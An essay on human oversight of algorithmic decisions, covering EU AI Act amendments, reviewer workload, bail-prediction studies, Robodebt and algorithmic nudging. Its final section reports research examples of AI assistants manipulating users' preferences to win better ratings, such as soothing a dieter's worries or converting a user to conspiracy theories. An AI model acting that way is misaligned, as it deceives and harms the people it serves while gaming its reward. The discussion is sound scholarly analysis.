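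The amendments exempt systems already in use on the relevant date unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A ride-hailing company that launched a fraud detector in 2027 could run it for years without meeting Article 14, though Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply. The amendments also weaken a general duty to train staff. Companies that supply or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

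### Three hundred flags a day

If Nadia receives 300 flags in an eight-hour day, she has 96 seconds for each, or 84 with an hour of breaks.

In 96 seconds she might spend 20 reading why the software flagged the trip, 40 comparing the route with a map, 20 looking for a road closure or a note from the driver, and 16 recording her decision. That is enough time to catch mistakes that are visible in the file. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens's draft on meaningful intervention gives the example of a misplaced comma that makes an amount look fraudulent, which a person would quickly recognise as a typo. But she would not have time to find out anything that isn't already in the file. Calling the driver may be the most important check, since fraud depends on what the driver intended, but a five-minute call would use up the time for three flags.

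Nadia could skim most flags and investigate a few. If she gave ten minutes to each of 30 flags, she would have three hours left for the other 270, or 40 seconds each, and she would have to choose the right 30 to investigate based on what she could see in 40 seconds. Giving all 300 flags ten minutes each would take 50 hours, which is more work than six full-time reviewers could do in a day. A company that bought the software to save on staff may not want to hire them.

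The Dutch draft sets no minimum review time, because the right amount depends on the decision, but it warns that daily targets can leave reviewers with too little. The authority replaced the draft with final guidance on 23 July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) reports that the final guidance requires manageable workloads, real power to override the algorithm, and monitoring of how often reviewers override it.

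The EDPS checklist, which EU institutions can use to assess themselves, is more specific. It proposes a maximum workload for each shift and no other tasks during oversight. It also proposes "stop-the-line" authority, which lets a reviewer who suspects a general fault halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. This authority could matter more than extra seconds per flag. If forty drivers took the same detour around the same closed bridge, Nadia would do better to suspend the detour rule than to clear their flags one at a time.

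Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call this kind of work systemic oversight. Someone examines results across many cases, then changes the system or how people use it. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm. In the hour Nadia takes to review 37 flags, a colleague who studied the week's flags together might find a fault that affects hundreds of drivers. But that would be too late for drivers who had already lost a week's income, so a company needs both kinds of oversight.

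### Flawed systems and misplaced blame

Ben Green, who studies technology policy at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can make things worse. Green reviewed 41 policy documents and found that they assume, without good evidence, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes Green's argument that such policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". An agency can answer doubts about an inaccurate tool by promising that an official will have the final say, and can then blame that official when the tool harms someone.

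From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm in Poland's job centres sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could override it, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor, they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

Green would move the main check from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of human oversight. The public would then review the agency's case, and the algorithm could be used only with democratic approval. For Nadia's employer, the first step would mean testing, before any driver's income is at stake, whether reviewers can spot wrongful flags in 96 seconds. The second step is harder to apply because a private company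 has no electorate, so a regulator would probably have to stand in for one.

Defenders of supervision can accept most of this. Even under the EDPS checklist, a system that often needs human intervention to avoid harm should not go into use until someone has fixed it. But defenders can add that no advance review will foresee every problem, such as a closed bridge, so someone must still be able to stop a running system. The main disagreement is over what to do when nobody knows whether supervision works. Green would keep the algorithm out of use, while the AI Act lets a company deploy it with a supervisor whose effectiveness is hard to test. Measured effects of human review are mixed, which makes Green's caution more persuasive for decisions that can deprive people of their income or freedom.

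Another objection is that the supervisor may take the blame when a system she barely controls fails. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it. After the fatal crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged the safety driver and decided not to charge Uber.

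The conditions of Sterz and colleagues partly answer this. If Nadia had no time to call a driver, she lacked the knowledge to be responsible for the mistake, and whoever set her workload is responsible instead. Some overseers seem to see their position this way. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on supervising drones, participants without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had less of a causal role in a crash than those who had one. But employers and courts may judge overseers differently.

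The risk of blame also affects how people supervise. If Nadia wrongly clears a fraudster, the override is recorded under her name, while a wrongful suspension looks like the software's mistake. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must justify each override may avoid overriding even when they should. A company could reduce this pressure by also asking Nadia for reasons when she confirms a flag, though this would take up some of her 96 seconds. The EDPS checklist calls for investigating the underlying causes of each failure rather than looking for a scapegoat.

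Wilson and colleagues accuse some companies and commentators of using the phrase "human in the loop" to make a system look safe without explaining what the person does. They call this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. The phrase made sense for remotely controlled robots, where an operator received sensor readings and sent commands back. Software that refuses a loan usually has no such loop. The phrase can also help a company argue that Article 22 does not cover its decisions.

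Wilson and colleagues recommend asking what effect the person has and what evidence there is for it. As with the police in Durham, how often Nadia agrees with the software cannot answer these questions. The EDPS checklist suggests inserting artificial errors to keep reviewers alert and measuring how they respond. Nadia's employer could mix 20 plainly mistaken flags into a week's work. If she cleared 19 of them, her low override rate would probably reflect good software. If she cleared three, the company could not rely on her to protect real drivers. Even a good score would show only that she can catch the kinds of mistake the company had thought to invent.

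## The case for the more accurate decider

A company can test a reviewer by planting mistaken flags among her cases and counting how many she catches. Supporters of the third view would run the same test on the software and give the decision to whichever made fewer mistakes. In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) apply this comparison to government agencies, asking whether a digital algorithm would do a job better than the people now doing it, not whether it would be perfect. Since the answer can differ from task to task, they want officials to decide case by case and to show that an algorithm would improve on current practice.

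Under this view, people would still choose what the software predicts, how high a risk must be before anyone acts on it, and how to audit the results, but they would no longer judge individual cases. The reason is concern for the people the decisions affect. A defendant jailed by mistake loses the same months of freedom however carefully the judge listened, so if a formula would make fewer such mistakes, keeping the judge means that more people are wrongly jailed.

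### Formulas and experts

The psychologist Paul Meehl started the modern debate in 1954 with a book that compared the predictions of trained professionals with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas generally did at least as well. Dawes added in a 1979 article, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, that a formula does not have to be a good one to match the professionals.

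Dawes's main example is graduate admissions in psychology at the University of Oregon. The formula adds up three facts about each applicant:

score = *w*₁ × test result + *w*₂ × college grades + *w*₃ × selectivity of the college

When a statistician fitted the weights to data on past students, the scores had a correlation of 0.38 with the ratings professors later gave the students (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The admissions committee's judgments had a correlation of 0.19. Dawes then put the three facts on a common scale, weighted them equally, and got 0.48. Fitted weights can do worse than equal ones because in a small sample they partly fit chance patterns. The committee's figure comes from only 23 students, so the exact gap is unreliable, but Dawes found the same pattern across many other studies.

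Dawes's explanation is that experts are good at knowing what to look for and bad at combining what they find. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded features of each and then rated the overall severity. Their ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival.

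Researchers have even improved on experts by imitating them. They fit a formula to an expert's past judgments, with no data on how the cases turned out, and then use the formula in the expert's place. The formula usually predicts outcomes better than the expert does, probably because it keeps the expert's general policy but drops the day-to-day variation in how the expert applies it.

A later review, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), broadly supports Meehl. It pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate than people on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, people did substantially better in 6% to 16%, and neither had a large advantage in the rest. Experienced judges did no better against the formulas than novices, and experts did relatively worse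 when they had interviews to draw on. Formulas therefore usually match or beat experts. Where the two are equally accurate, the choice may depend on cost or on the value of giving people a hearing.

Dawes also thought it unethical to prefer intuition without evidence that it works. When a psychology department rejected a young woman on her numbers alone, she complained that nobody there could tell what she was like. Dawes agreed, but doubted that an interview would have told them either. Her grades recorded more than three years of work, while an interview lasts half an hour. He also warned that if a committee admits someone with a low score because of a special talent, it must turn away someone with a higher score, whose talents it may never have looked for. That is a good argument against exceptions where places are limited, but a weaker one where they are not, since a company that excuses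 one driver's low rating need not remove another driver.

Neither the formula nor the committee predicted well. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16% of the variation in students' later ratings. Dawes accepted this and thought much of the remaining variation was chance, which no method would predict. The more accurate decider may therefore still be wrong about many people.

### Noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, draw attention to another weakness of human judgment. Noise is unwanted variation between judgments of the same case, such as when two doctors give identical patients different diagnoses. A newspaper essay based on the book, Kahneman and Sibony (2021), in *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’*, explains the difference from bias with a bathroom scale. A scale that reads too high on average is biased, and one that gives a different reading each time you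 step on it is noisy. If we measure error by its average square, the two simply add up:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Noise does harm even without bias. If two insurance underwriters quote €800 and €1,200 for a risk worth €1,000, both have made a mistake, even though they are right on average.

Human decisions about the same case can vary widely. In a 1981 study, 208 US federal judges chose sentences for the same 16 written cases. The mean sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random differed by more than three and a half years on average. In 2015, 48 underwriters at one insurance company priced the same risks. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%. Some of this variation, or noise, comes from mood or fatigue, and some from judges who are consistently harsher than their colleagues. The largest part usually comes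 from judges treating particular kinds of cases differently, as when one is hard on fraud and easy on young offenders while another is the reverse.

The sentencing figures do not show how much of the variation was error, because judges may disagree about what punishment is for and no later event reveals the correct sentence. A defendant can still fairly complain that years of his life depend on which judge he gets. Error is easier to measure in insurance pricing, because claims eventually show which underwriter was closer to the right price.

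Sunstein (2022) writes in *Governing by Algorithm* that algorithms eliminate noise. That is true of a fixed formula, which always gives the same answer to the same inputs, but a language model may answer the same question differently on a second try. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy. A rule that sentenced every robber to seven years would have no noise, but it would ignore everything that makes one robbery worse than another. Eliminating noise is a reason to prefer a formula only if the formula also predicts well.

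### Bail in New York

The best-known test of whether an algorithm could outdo judges concerns bail. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied how judges in New York City decide whom to jail before trial. The data, which Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) describe in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, cover arrests from November 2008 to November 2013, of which 758,027 led to a decision to release or detain. The records include the charge, the defendant's criminal history and any earlier failure to appear in court, as well as the judge's decision and whether defendants who were released returned to court. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on such records to predict who would fail to appear.

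Comparisons of this kind face two problems. The first, known as selective labels, is that researchers see what happens only to defendants whom a judge released. Suppose 100 defendants look identical on paper. A judge releases 80, of whom eight miss their court date, and jails the other 20 because of something she noticed in the courtroom. If only two of those 20 would have missed court, her impression was worthless. If ten would have, she noticed something real, and a model that gives all 100 a risk of 10% would wrongly treat the 20 as safe to release. Researchers cannot tell from the records which is true. Some assume that jailed people would have behaved like released people with the same score, but this presupposes that the judge knew nothing useful beyond the score.

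Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of this problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Within a given courtroom and shift, cases are assigned more or less at random, so both kinds of judge see similar defendants. If a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80, the researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, whose behaviour they can observe, and have the algorithm pick the ten riskiest to jail. That leaves 80 people released, as many as the strict judge released. If fewer of these 80 miss court than of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose the extra ten to jail better than the strict judge did. This comparison doesn't require the researchers to guess how a jailed person would have behaved.

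This method does not work for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jail. For those defendants, the team ran simulations under a range of assumptions about how much riskier they were than their records indicated.

The other obstacle is omitted payoffs, which are aims of the judge that the algorithm doesn't account for. A judge might release a father even though he is likely to miss court, because in jail he would lose his job and his children would be left alone. An algorithm that predicts only missed court dates would count this as a mistake. Bail suits the comparison better than sentencing because the law gives bail judges a narrow task, while a sentence may also reflect deterrence or what the offender deserves. Kleinberg and colleagues checked whether concerns about violent crime, racial inequality, employment or family could explain their results, and the gains remained.

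In one simulation, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did. Alternatively, it could jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. Both reductions come from the same improvement, so a city could not have both in full. The algorithm could also reduce racial disparities at the same time. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court, though violent crime also fell in the simulations.

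The judges had most trouble with the riskiest defendants. They released 48.5% of the people whom the algorithm placed in the top 1% for risk, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. Stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk, not just from this group. In *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (2023), a lecture published on the Blog of the APA, Sunstein blames "current offense bias", the judges' tendency to treat a high-risk person as safe if the current charge was minor and a low-risk person as dangerous if it was serious. As Dawes might have expected, a model that only imitated the judges' decisions did better than the judges.

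### Replacing some decisions or all of them

*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) reanalyzes the New York data and gives a more limited result. Kleinberg and colleagues compared all the judges together with one algorithm, a method that works best if the judges share aims and have equally good private information. Rambachan looked at judges one at a time and allowed for differences in their aims and private information.

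Rambachan's method looks for decisions that have no reasonable explanation. It assumes that only certain facts, such as race and age, affect how a judge weighs jail against a missed court date. Everything else in the file matters only as a clue to risk. The method compares two groups of defendants who are alike in race and age but have different records. The judge releases people from one group and jails people from the other. The cases of more lenient judges set an upper limit on the share of the jailed people who would have missed court if released. If the released people missed court at a rate above that limit, the judge ranked the two groups' risk in the wrong order, and neither private information nor any aim the method allows can explain the error.

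Rambachan applied this test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases and found that at least 20% of them made systematic mistakes. Those judges reacted too little to the difference between very safe and very risky defendants. The other judges may have made systematic mistakes too.

An earlier version of the paper, Rambachan (2021), compares such judges with an algorithm that replaces them. If the algorithm took over only the decisions at the two extremes of risk, where the mistakes occurred, the results were never worse than the judges' and up to 20% better. If it took over every decision, the results depended on the relative weight given to missed court dates and detention, and under some weightings they were up to 25% worse. These percentages compare each policy's worst case, in which the unseen defendants behave as badly for that policy as the data allow, so they are not forecasts. A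 plausible reason for the difference is that judges know something useful about the cases in the middle, which full automation would lose.

Rambachan and Ludwig acknowledge that a judge's preferences can look like prediction errors in the test when the data omit something she considers. The data do not record whether a defendant is married, for example. If a judge is reluctant to jail people in a certain family situation, and those people also miss court more often, her sympathy may look like bad prediction. New York also changed its bail law in 2019, so today's judges may make different mistakes. Even so, the reanalysis is good evidence for automating the clearest decisions, though poor evidence for removing judges altogether.

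Much also depends on which algorithm a court would use. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that most courts with risk tools use older and simpler formulas than the New York model. In a 2025 study it describes, one such tool, the Public Safety Assessment, made more mistakes than judges working alone and recommended cash bail too often. On the third view, the court in that study should rely on its judges rather than the tool. None of these comparisons settles what happens when a judge sees the algorithm's advice and may override it.

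### The choice left in a threshold

A court with accurate risk scores must still decide whom to jail. Suppose a perfectly calibrated algorithm, one whose percentages match actual rates of offending, sorts 1,000 defendants by their risk of offending before trial: 600 at 5%, 300 at 20% and 100 at 50%. If the court released everyone, it could expect 30 offences from the first group, 60 from the second and 50 from the third.

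| Whom the court detains | People held | Held needlessly | Offences that still occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 140 |
| Only the 50% group | 100 | 50 | 90 |
| Everyone at 20% or above | 400 | 290 | 30 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 860 | 0 |

Moving from the second rule to the third prevents 60 offences and jails another 300 people, 240 of them needlessly, meaning that they would not have offended. No further data about the defendants could show whether that is worth it.

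The choice can at least be made explicit. Let *H* be the harm of an offence, *D* the harm of detaining one person, and *p* the person's risk. Detention then prevents more harm than it does if

*p* × *H* > *D*, or equivalently *p* > *D*/*H*

Someone who thinks an offence is ten times as bad as a detention should set the threshold at 10% and jail the middle group, while someone who thinks it is only three times as bad should set it at about 33% and release them. Judges make the same trade-off, mostly without stating it, and two judges in the same courthouse may make it differently. Supporters of the third view think a single public threshold increases human control, because voters and legislators can see it and argue about it. The drawback is that a judge may not change it for an individual defendant.

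A more accurate algorithm offers better options, but someone must still choose between them. Suppose it could split the middle group into 100 people with a 50% risk and 200 with a 5% risk. Detaining everyone with a 50% risk would now mean holding 200 people, 100 of them needlessly, and 40 offences would still occur. Compared with the old rule of detaining only the 50% group, this would prevent 50 more offences but add 50 needless detentions. There would also be 190 fewer needless detentions than under the old 20% rule, with ten more offences.

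People must also decide what accuracy means. If 5% of defendants reoffend, a program that calls everybody safe is right 95% of the time but identifies none of those who reoffend. Researchers therefore often use the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who goes on to offend than to one who does not. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect tool scores 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools that scored between 0.64 and 0.73, which is clearly better than chance but far from perfect.

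What a tool predicts matters as much as how accurately it predicts. Many tools predict rearrest, because courts have no record of crimes that nobody reported. If police patrol one district more heavily, its residents will look riskier than people elsewhere who behave in the same way. A tool could then predict its target very accurately and still treat those residents unfairly. An audit should therefore check the target as well as the score, and compare mistakes between groups. Auditors also have to choose a standard of fairness, because some standards conflict. If two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool generally cannot make its "high risk" label equally reliable for both while also giving them the same rates of false alarms and missed offenders.

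### AI and physicians

Dawes left people to choose and record the facts that a formula combines. Language models can now do part of that work, since they can read a patient's notes and choose what to ask next. In 2025 Microsoft researchers tested a system called MAI-DxO on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It started with a short description of each patient, then asked questions and ordered tests before giving a diagnosis. With OpenAI's o3 model, it was right in about 80% of cases, while practising physicians from the United States and Britain averaged about 20%.

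The physicians had a harder task than in ordinary practice because they could not look anything up or ask a colleague. Every patient in the test had a disease that someone had eventually identified, so the result does not show how often the system would diagnose an illness in a healthy person. That rate matters a great deal in a clinic where most patients have nothing serious.

A 2026 study by researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston comes closer to ordinary work, because it used the records of 76 real emergency patients. An OpenAI model, given the notes available when patients first arrived, named the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, in about two thirds of cases. Two experienced physicians did so in about half. The doctors who graded the answers did not know which came from the model. But the physicians, like the model, worked only from written notes,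 so they could not use what a doctor learns from seeing and examining a patient.

Both studies used models that are now well behind the best, so the gap on tasks like these has probably grown. The studies support the third view for the narrow task of diagnosing disease from written information. Choosing a treatment raises the problem of omitted payoffs again. A patient with cancer may prefer a few good months at home to a longer life in hospital, and her doctor cannot infer her preference from a more accurate diagnosis.

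### One faulty rule, many wrong decisions

The main objection to the third view is that an algorithm repeats its mistakes. A welfare officer who misunderstands a rule harms only the people whose cases she handles, while the same error in software harms everyone the rule applies to.

Robodebt, the Australian scheme in which staff had targets for issuing debt notices, shows how this happens. Welfare payments depended on a person's income each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures. The software often divided the annual figure by 26 and used the result as the person's income for every fortnight. A man might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lose his job, and truthfully report no income while claiming benefits for the other half. The software would average his A$26,000 in earnings to A$1,000 a fortnight and treat that amount as undeclared income for each fortnight he was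 on benefits. He would then owe money unless he could find old payslips to prove otherwise.

The averaging method was reliable only for people with steady earnings, which many people on benefits do not have. The government demanded about A$1.76 billion from more than 400,000 people before it accepted that debts based on averaging alone were unlawful.

Supporters of the third view can answer that Robodebt never passed their test. Nobody showed that averaging was more accurate than the older practice of asking employers for pay records, and it plainly was not. This reply is fair, but it does not fully answer the objection, because an algorithm can be more accurate overall and still fail one group every time. Suppose that officers wrongly refuse 50 of every 1,000 claims, more or less at random, and that software wrongly refuses only 30, all from seasonal workers. The software makes fewer mistakes,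 but a seasonal worker is much worse off. If one officer refuses her, another may approve her next year, but the software will refuse her each time she applies, at every office that uses it.

A further reply is that a uniform error is easier to find and repair. An auditor could have exposed the fault in Robodebt with one invented file, for a person who worked half the year and claimed benefits for the rest, whereas finding the scattered mistakes of a thousand officers would mean checking many files. Once somebody finds a faulty rule, a programmer can correct it for everyone at once, and the records show whom it affected. The Australian government was able to identify and refund the people who had paid debts based on averaging. It could hardly have done the same for people wronged by tired or careless officers.

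Robodebt supports the claim about repair better than the claim about discovery. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law. People who received the notices complained publicly from the start of 2017, and some won their appeals. But the government kept using the method until late 2019, when it faced a challenge in the Federal Court. The fault was easy to find, but those with the power to stop the scheme were counting on the money it was supposed to recover. An audit protects people from a faulty rule only if the auditor does not answer to whoever gains from the fault and can make the agency stop using the rule.

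## The case for letting algorithms guide choices

Bail judges, and the algorithms that replace them, make decisions about other people. The fourth view concerns choices that mainly affect the person choosing, such as what to eat or how much to save. People make mistakes in these choices too, and on this view algorithms may steer people towards what is good for them, as long as they stay free to refuse.

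The argument comes from *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (2003), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler. They imagine a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever comes first in the line. She has to put something first. She could choose the order that leaves customers best off, choose at random, try to make them as fat as possible, or give them what she thinks they would choose on their own. Hardly anyone would defend choosing at random or trying to make customers fat. The last option sounds more respectful, but customers whose choices depend on the order may have no settled preference for her to follow.

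In outline, the argument runs:

1. Someone has to present the options in some way, and the presentation affects what people choose.
2. People make predictable mistakes, especially in choices they rarely face or know little about.
3. Whoever presents the options should therefore arrange them to help people choose better.
4. People should remain free to choose otherwise, which also protects them if the planner is wrong.

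Sunstein and Thaler call this position libertarian paternalism. Its usual tool is the nudge, a change in presentation that alters choices without removing options or changing their cost much. A well-known example is automatic enrolment in a workplace retirement plan, where workers join unless they opt out. Far more of them save this way than when they have to sign up.

The first step proves less than it seems to, because the director can avoid aiming at her customers' welfare even though she cannot avoid influencing them. For example, she could change the order of the food every day. She could also make customers say what they want before they see any food. Sunstein and Thaler reply that forcing people to choose is paternalistic too, since some would rather not choose. Even so, the case for steering depends mostly on whether the planner knows what is good for people, and people differ a great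 deal.

### Choice engines

In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2024) accepts that giving everyone the same nudge can fail to help the people it should help. Calorie labels seem to affect people with good self-control more than people who struggle with it. Some households would pay not to receive reports on their energy use, even though the reports save people money on average.

His remedy is the "choice engine", a tool, usually online, that asks people about themselves and recommends one or more options. One study he cites found that car buyers valued a dollar of future fuel costs at only 16 to 39 cents of the purchase price. An engine could ask a buyer how she uses a car, add up the fuel costs, and rank a few models as good, better and best, with a different ranking for someone who hardly drives. Other research suggests that buyers do pay attention to fuel costs, so a good engine would have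 to check for the bias before correcting it.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, put the problem more formally. Let *D*(*X*) be what a person chooses, given her preferences and circumstances *X*, and *D\**(*X*) what she would choose after careful thought about all the information available at the time. Her error is

ε(*X*) = *D*(*X*) − *D\**(*X*)

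Leaving people alone makes sense if their errors are close to zero. An ordinary nudge relies on everyone erring in the same direction. A typical recommender system relies on errors averaging out among similar people, so that past choices are a good guide. Ludwig and colleagues want algorithms that allow for errors of different sizes and directions. Such an algorithm might help one worker save more and another, who is about to be evicted, save less.

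They call the target "reflective equilibrium", a term they borrow from the philosopher John Rawls. Nobody can observe it directly, so they propose testing for it by giving a small random sample of users further information and suggestions. Users who have already reached a considered choice should be less likely to change it. The test is useful, but a person may also stick to a choice out of stubbornness.

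Supporters can also argue that algorithms help people who face too many options. *Are You Sure This is What You Really Want?* (Lara and del Valle, 2026) sets out this argument before criticising it. Nobody has time to look through every film, job or investment fund, and options that people never find are of little use to them. A filter that fits a person's aims lets her act on them and saves her time, and she can still ignore its suggestions.

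The argument depends on how well the algorithm's recommendations fit people's aims. Lara and del Valle object that most recommender systems infer those aims from clicks. A woman who has always clicked on romantic films may want to become someone who watches historical ones. The system will keep offering her romances, and asking her to rate them will not help, because she can only rate what she sees.

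### Four ways to guide a saver

Suppose Ana is 37, earns $4,000 a month and has no retirement savings. She owes $3,000 on a credit card that charges 24% interest a year. Her employer will match whatever she pays into its retirement plan, up to 4% of her salary, or $160 a month. Leaving tax aside, she should probably take the full match, since it doubles her money at once. Beyond that, her money might earn 5% a year in the plan, but putting it toward the card would save her 24%. A standard default contribution of 10% of her salary would put $240 a month into the plan that she should use to pay off the card first. She also spends $150 a month on visits to her elderly mother, and no financial record shows how much those visits matter to her.

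An assistant could **inform** Ana about the match and the cost of her debt. She keeps all her options and gains agency, because she can now use a benefit she may not have known about. She usually gains autonomy too, since she has more information to reason with. But the wording can still sway her. Sunstein and Thaler point out that patients are much more likely to accept an operation when told that 90% of patients are alive after five years than when told that 10% are dead.

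If the assistant **recommends** saving 4%, Ana keeps the same options and no longer needs to do the sums. She keeps her autonomy if she considers the reasons and perhaps decides that the visits come first, but if she accepts every recommendation because the last ten were good, the assistant is setting her priorities.

With a **default**, the assistant enrols Ana at 4% unless she refuses. She keeps nearly all her freedom of choice if refusing takes one click, but each extra form or "are you sure?" message reduces it. She will save even if she never makes a decision. But Ludwig and colleagues warn that people who do not realise they are saving may borrow more when they run short, in Ana's case at 24%. A default also puts her autonomy at risk, because her silence could mean that she agrees or that she never opened the email.

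Save More Tomorrow, a scheme designed by Thaler and the economist Shlomo Benartzi, reduces this problem by letting workers set their own default. In its first trial, 286 of 315 workers were interested in talking to a financial adviser. Of those who met the adviser, 28% raised their savings at once, 56% chose to start with their next pay rise, and 16% did neither. Ludwig and colleagues think that an algorithm could do the adviser's job. A worker who commits part of her next pay rise has made a decision, even though software carries it out later.

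Finally, the assistant could **act unasked** and move Ana's money into the plan without telling her first. If she cannot withdraw it before she retires, she loses the freedom to spend it on anything else. She may end up richer, but she has less agency, because the assistant moved the money instead of her, and less autonomy, because her own reasons played no part. The situation is different if the assistant raises her contributions because she told it to last January.

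Most defenders of nudges would go no further than setting defaults. Sunstein (2026), in *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, distinguishes them from "coercive paternalists", who think that research on people's mistakes also supports bans and mandates. In *Brave New World?* he leaves some room for these himself, treating freedom of choice as a strong presumption that large and widespread harm to people's future selves could override.

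### When guidance is acceptable

Defenders generally accept three conditions. The first is that people can see the guidance. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, cites Sunstein's requirement that nudges be open to public scrutiny, but doubts that personalised software can meet it, because it constantly rearranges the options in ways hard to follow. A partial answer is that Ana needs to know that the assistant enrolled her, what it is trying to achieve and who pays for it, but doesn't need to understand every calculation.

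The person being guided must also be able to refuse easily. *Libertarian Paternalism* (2016) quotes Thaler and Sunstein's definition of a nudge, which requires it to be "easy and cheap to avoid".

The last condition, that algorithms should guide people towards what they would endorse on reflection, is the most demanding. Under it, an algorithm should not steer Ana towards a larger pension if she would still rather visit her mother after thinking it over.

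### Advice that serves the designer

An employer, bank or fund company may well build Ana's assistant and could use it to sell its own products. Sunstein himself worries about this. In 2024 he asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car, and it listed ten techniques, such as showing buyers luxury models first to make the target car seem cheap.

Even a small bias can be costly. If Ana and her employer together pay in $320 a month for 30 years and the fund earns 5% a year, she will have about $266,000. If higher fees reduce the return to 4%, she will have about $222,000. The default and the opt-out button could look the same in both cases.

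Sunstein's answer is regulation, and he suggests that the law could restrict hidden fees and options that are clearly worse than others on offer. He leaves open whether designers should count as fiduciaries, who have a legal duty to put their clients' interests first. Sunstein and Bar-Gill (2026), in *Algorithmic Harm*, add that personalisation can harm consumers who have little information or strong biases. These are the people choice engines should help most, and they are probably the least likely to notice bad advice and refuse it.

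Ludwig and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that firms invent new tricks faster than regulators can ban them, but that an algorithm could keep up, much as a spam filter does. This would protect Ana only if the algorithm acted in her interest. The objection therefore does not rule out guidance in general, but it is a strong reason to distrust guidance from anyone who earns more from some of her choices than from others.

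### Advice that changes what people want

An honest assistant can still go wrong if its advice changes the preferences by which people judge it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant is trained to satisfy her in the future, and it learns that soothing her worries about her health does this better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly content, though she would have been horrified by this when she first asked for help.

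To model such cases, Carroll and colleagues let a person's ratings depend on her state of mind, θ, which the system can change. Leaving out the state of the outside world, a system that maximises her satisfaction at each moment maximises

Σ *R*(*a*ₜ, θₜ)

where *a*ₜ is what the system does at step *t* and *R* is how she rates it in her state of mind at that step. In another of their examples, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. His total is positive by the third step, so a system that looks at least that far ahead will convert him.

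Replacing θₜ with θ₀, his state of mind at the start, protects Bob if he begins as a sceptic. If he begins as a believer, however, the system will try to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, and find a problem with each:

| Preferences that count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The system gains by making her easier to satisfy |
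| Those she has at the end | The system may use any means to win her final approval |
| Those she had at the start | She may be unable to change her mind, or may become unhappy pursuing an old goal |
| Those she would have had without the system | The system cannot help her improve on them, and may still influence her badly |
| Those at each moment, if the system leaves their natural development unchanged | The system may have to do almost nothing |
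| Those at the present moment only, ignoring the future | The system ignores later harm, as with clickbait |
| One set that the designers consider correct | Someone has to decide which set is correct |
| All those she could come to have, each of which must rate the system at least as good as inaction | Often only inaction passes |

The mathematics cannot show which changes are good. Bob's numbers would also fit a child who hates her first piano lesson but later loves playing.

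Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* makes a similar objection to Sunstein's *Liberal AI* (2026), which argues that choice engines can preserve autonomy and respect dignity. An engine that steers people towards what they would choose without bias has to decide which of their wishes are biases. Suppose Ana's assistant treats her visits to her mother as a failure to think ahead. She goes less often, they grow apart, and after some years she agrees that the trips were not worth the fare. The money she saved may give her more agency, but she has lost some autonomy because her standard for a good choice now comes partly from the assistant.

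One reply is that all advice changes people, including advice from friends and teachers. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, therefore want to limit AI's influence instead of trying to eliminate it. Among other things, a system should avoid increasing the conflict between a person's short-term wants and deeper values, and the person should still endorse the result later. The second requirement does not help Alice, since her later self endorses everything. It has to be combined with another of their proposals, a limit on how far the system may shift a person's preferences, and someone must set that limit.

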